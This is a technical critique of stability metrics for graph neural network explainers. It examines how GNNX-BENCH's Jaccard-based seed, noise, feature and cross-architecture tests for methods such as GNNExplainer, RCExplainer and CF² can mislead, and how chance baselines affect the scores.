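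If every weight is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the stability $\rho$ is about 0.65 on a large graph, although Nerini and colleagues describe a stability of 0 as completely random. Their recommended minimum of 0.80 is therefore only about 0.15 above chance.

This doesn't prove that GNNExplainer's rankings were unstable in Nerini and colleagues' experiments, which covered nodes and edges instead of whole graphs, but it does mean that their 0.96 is compatible with the 0.18 in GNNX-BENCH. They advise running GNNExplainer and GraphMask several times before relying on the results. A user could then report how often each edge appears among the top 10.

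### Noise in the graph

To test stability against noise, Kosan and colleagues added random edges between unconnected nodes and compared the highest-scoring edges before and after. RCExplainer and PGExplainer were consistently among the more stable methods, while the transductive GNNExplainer and CF² were less stable. Kosan and colleagues attribute this to the fact that transductive methods cannot generalise to unseen data.

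Explanations may change after noise is added simply because they vary between runs. GNNExplainer scores 0.18 on IMDB-B when only the seed changes, so a similar score after adding edges would not show that the noise had any effect. A noise test therefore needs a control that reruns the explainer on the unchanged graph.

Noise levels are also hard to compare across datasets. Adding five edges increases the edge count of an average AIDS molecule by 31%, but that of an average IMDB-B network by 5%. Noise usually lowered the sufficiency of 10-edge explanations on Mutagenicity and AIDS, while on Proteins and IMDB-B sufficiency changed little for some methods.

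Kosan and colleagues also tried an edge-flipping attack, which can delete edges as well as add them. Stability fell further than with random additions. Some of that fall is unavoidable, because an explainer can't return an edge that no longer exists. If the attack deletes one edge of a 10-edge explanation and the explainer replaces it with another but keeps the other nine, the Jaccard index is 9/11, or 0.82.

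*Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile* (2024) searches for the changes to a graph that most damage the explanation while leaving the model's predictions correct. Changing two edges could replace 70% of the edges in an explanation. For a 10-edge explanation, the original and new versions would share only three edges, giving a Jaccard index of 0.18. This shows what an attacker could achieve, which may be far worse than the effect of ordinary data errors.

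The choice of altered graphs can change a stability score even if the explainer stays the same. *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection* (2026) tests SubgraphX by generating altered graphs, keeping those most similar to the original and rerunning the search on each. It does this with two similarity measures. SubgraphX's stability score differs between them, even though its explanations for the original graph are identical.

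#### Changed features

For the feature test, Kosan and colleagues altered the features of between 10% and 50% of the nodes. On Proteins, whose features are continuous, they shifted each value by at most a tenth of its standard deviation. On datasets with discrete features, they replaced the feature with a randomly chosen one. GNNExplainer was the least stable factual method on both datasets for which they show results.

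These tests differ greatly in how much they change the input. The shift on Proteins is small enough that a changed explanation is probably a fault. Replacing the elements of half the atoms in a 30-atom molecule alters 15 atoms, so an unchanged explanation would be more suspicious than a changed one.

### Another base model

Explanations differ more between architectures than between seeds. For 10-edge explanations on Proteins, RCExplainer's average Jaccard index is 0.88 between seeds but 0.40 between the GCN and the other three architectures. On IMDB-B, the corresponding values are 0.73 and 0.30. Kosan and colleagues call stability across architectures the hardest objective and treat these differences as a weakness of the explainers.

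Yet the differences may be correct, since RCExplainer's validity on AIDS varies widely with the base model, and the models therefore evidently respond differently to deleted edges. But RCExplainer also has to be retrained for each base model, and the index alone can't show whether its large drop comes from that training or from differences in how the models make predictions.

The test is even less informative for GNNExplainer. Its average on Proteins is 0.28 both between seeds and between architectures, and on IMDB-B it is 0.18 between seeds and 0.17 between architectures. Its explanations vary so much between runs that changing the base model makes almost no further difference.

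Explanations from different models should be compared only where the models make the same prediction, since there is no reason to expect an explanation of "mutagenic" to match one of "harmless". On MUTAG, the GCN and the GAT differ in accuracy by almost nine percentage points, so on average they disagree on at least that share of the test molecules.

A seed can also apply to the base model. Each new seed in the *GRAFT* experiments initialises a new network, whereas GNNX-BENCH's seed test changes only the explainer. With a GCN on Cora, the features that *GRAFT* selects have a Jaccard index of 0.90 across seeds, and the cross-architecture mean is 0.43. With a GAT on CiteSeer, another citation network, the index across seeds is only 0.11. These figures reflect both any instability in the method and real differences between the trained networks.

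### Whole graphs or edits

GNNX-BENCH uses the Jaccard index to measure stability across seeds, but it compares only the selected edges for factual explanations and the entire edited graphs for counterfactual ones. The edited graphs include all the edges that neither run touched, which raises the counterfactual scores. Higher scores therefore don't establish that counterfactual explanations are more stable. On Mutagenicity, for example, RCExplainer scores between 0.96 and 0.98 across seeds as a counterfactual explainer and averages 0.72 as a factual one.

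Suppose two runs each delete a different edge from a 30-edge graph. The edited graphs share 28 of the original 30 edges, so their index is 28/30, or 0.93. The index for the deleted edges alone is 0.

An explainer that deleted a random bond each time would score about 0.94 on an average Mutagenicity molecule, so RCExplainer's 0.96 is much less impressive than it looks. If every molecule had 31 bonds and every edit deleted one bond, two runs would choose the same bond about 40% of the time at a score of 0.96 and about 70% of the time at 0.98.

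Kosan and colleagues recognise that small edits leave the counterfactual graphs similar to the original and hence to each other. They still treat the high scores as evidence of stability, and they conclude that RCExplainer is "agnostic" to how the different architectures combine messages. On Mutagenicity, its scores against the GCN are 0.95 for the GAT and GraphSAGE and 0.94 for the GIN, but random single deletions would produce about the same scores. CLEAR scores low, for example 0.19 to 0.20 across seeds on AIDS, largely because it makes hundreds of edits.

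Comparing whole graphs can also make an explainer look less stable than it is. If a noise test adds five edges to a 31-edge graph and the explainer deletes the same edge with and without the noise, the edited graphs have 30 and 35 edges and share 30. Their Jaccard index is 0.86 although the edit hasn't changed. This may be why RCExplainer and CF² have nearly identical Jaccard scores under noise.

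#### Agreement among successes

The counterfactual scores also cover only graphs for which both runs found a counterfactual. On MUTAG, RCExplainer's validity was 60% with the first seed and 40% with the second, or 12 and 8 of about 20 test molecules. The reported similarity of 0.98 therefore excludes at least four molecules that had a counterfactual in the first run but not in the second.

For CF² on AIDS, the first and third seeds have a perfect score of 1.0, but the third succeeded on only about 1% of 200 test molecules, so its score is based on two molecules at most.

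On MUTAG, success and similarity can diverge widely under feature noise. After Kosan and colleagues altered 10% of the nodes, RCExplainer found no counterfactuals, so it has no Jaccard similarity score. They describe CF² as markedly more stable on this dataset, but its only available similarity scores are 0.19 and 0.29. CF²'s validity also rose from 10% without noise to 75% when they altered 20% of the nodes.

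Comparing only the sets of edits would keep untouched edges out of the score. Scoring a graph as 0 when only one run finds a counterfactual would make the score reflect the counterfactual lost in the other. Counting the graphs on which both runs fail separately would keep shared failure from being mistaken for agreement. A counterfactual score for one deleted edge and a factual score for ten kept edges would still need separate chance levels, because in a 31-edge graph two random single-edge deletions coincide 3% of the time, while two random 10-edge explanations have an average Jaccard index of 0.20.
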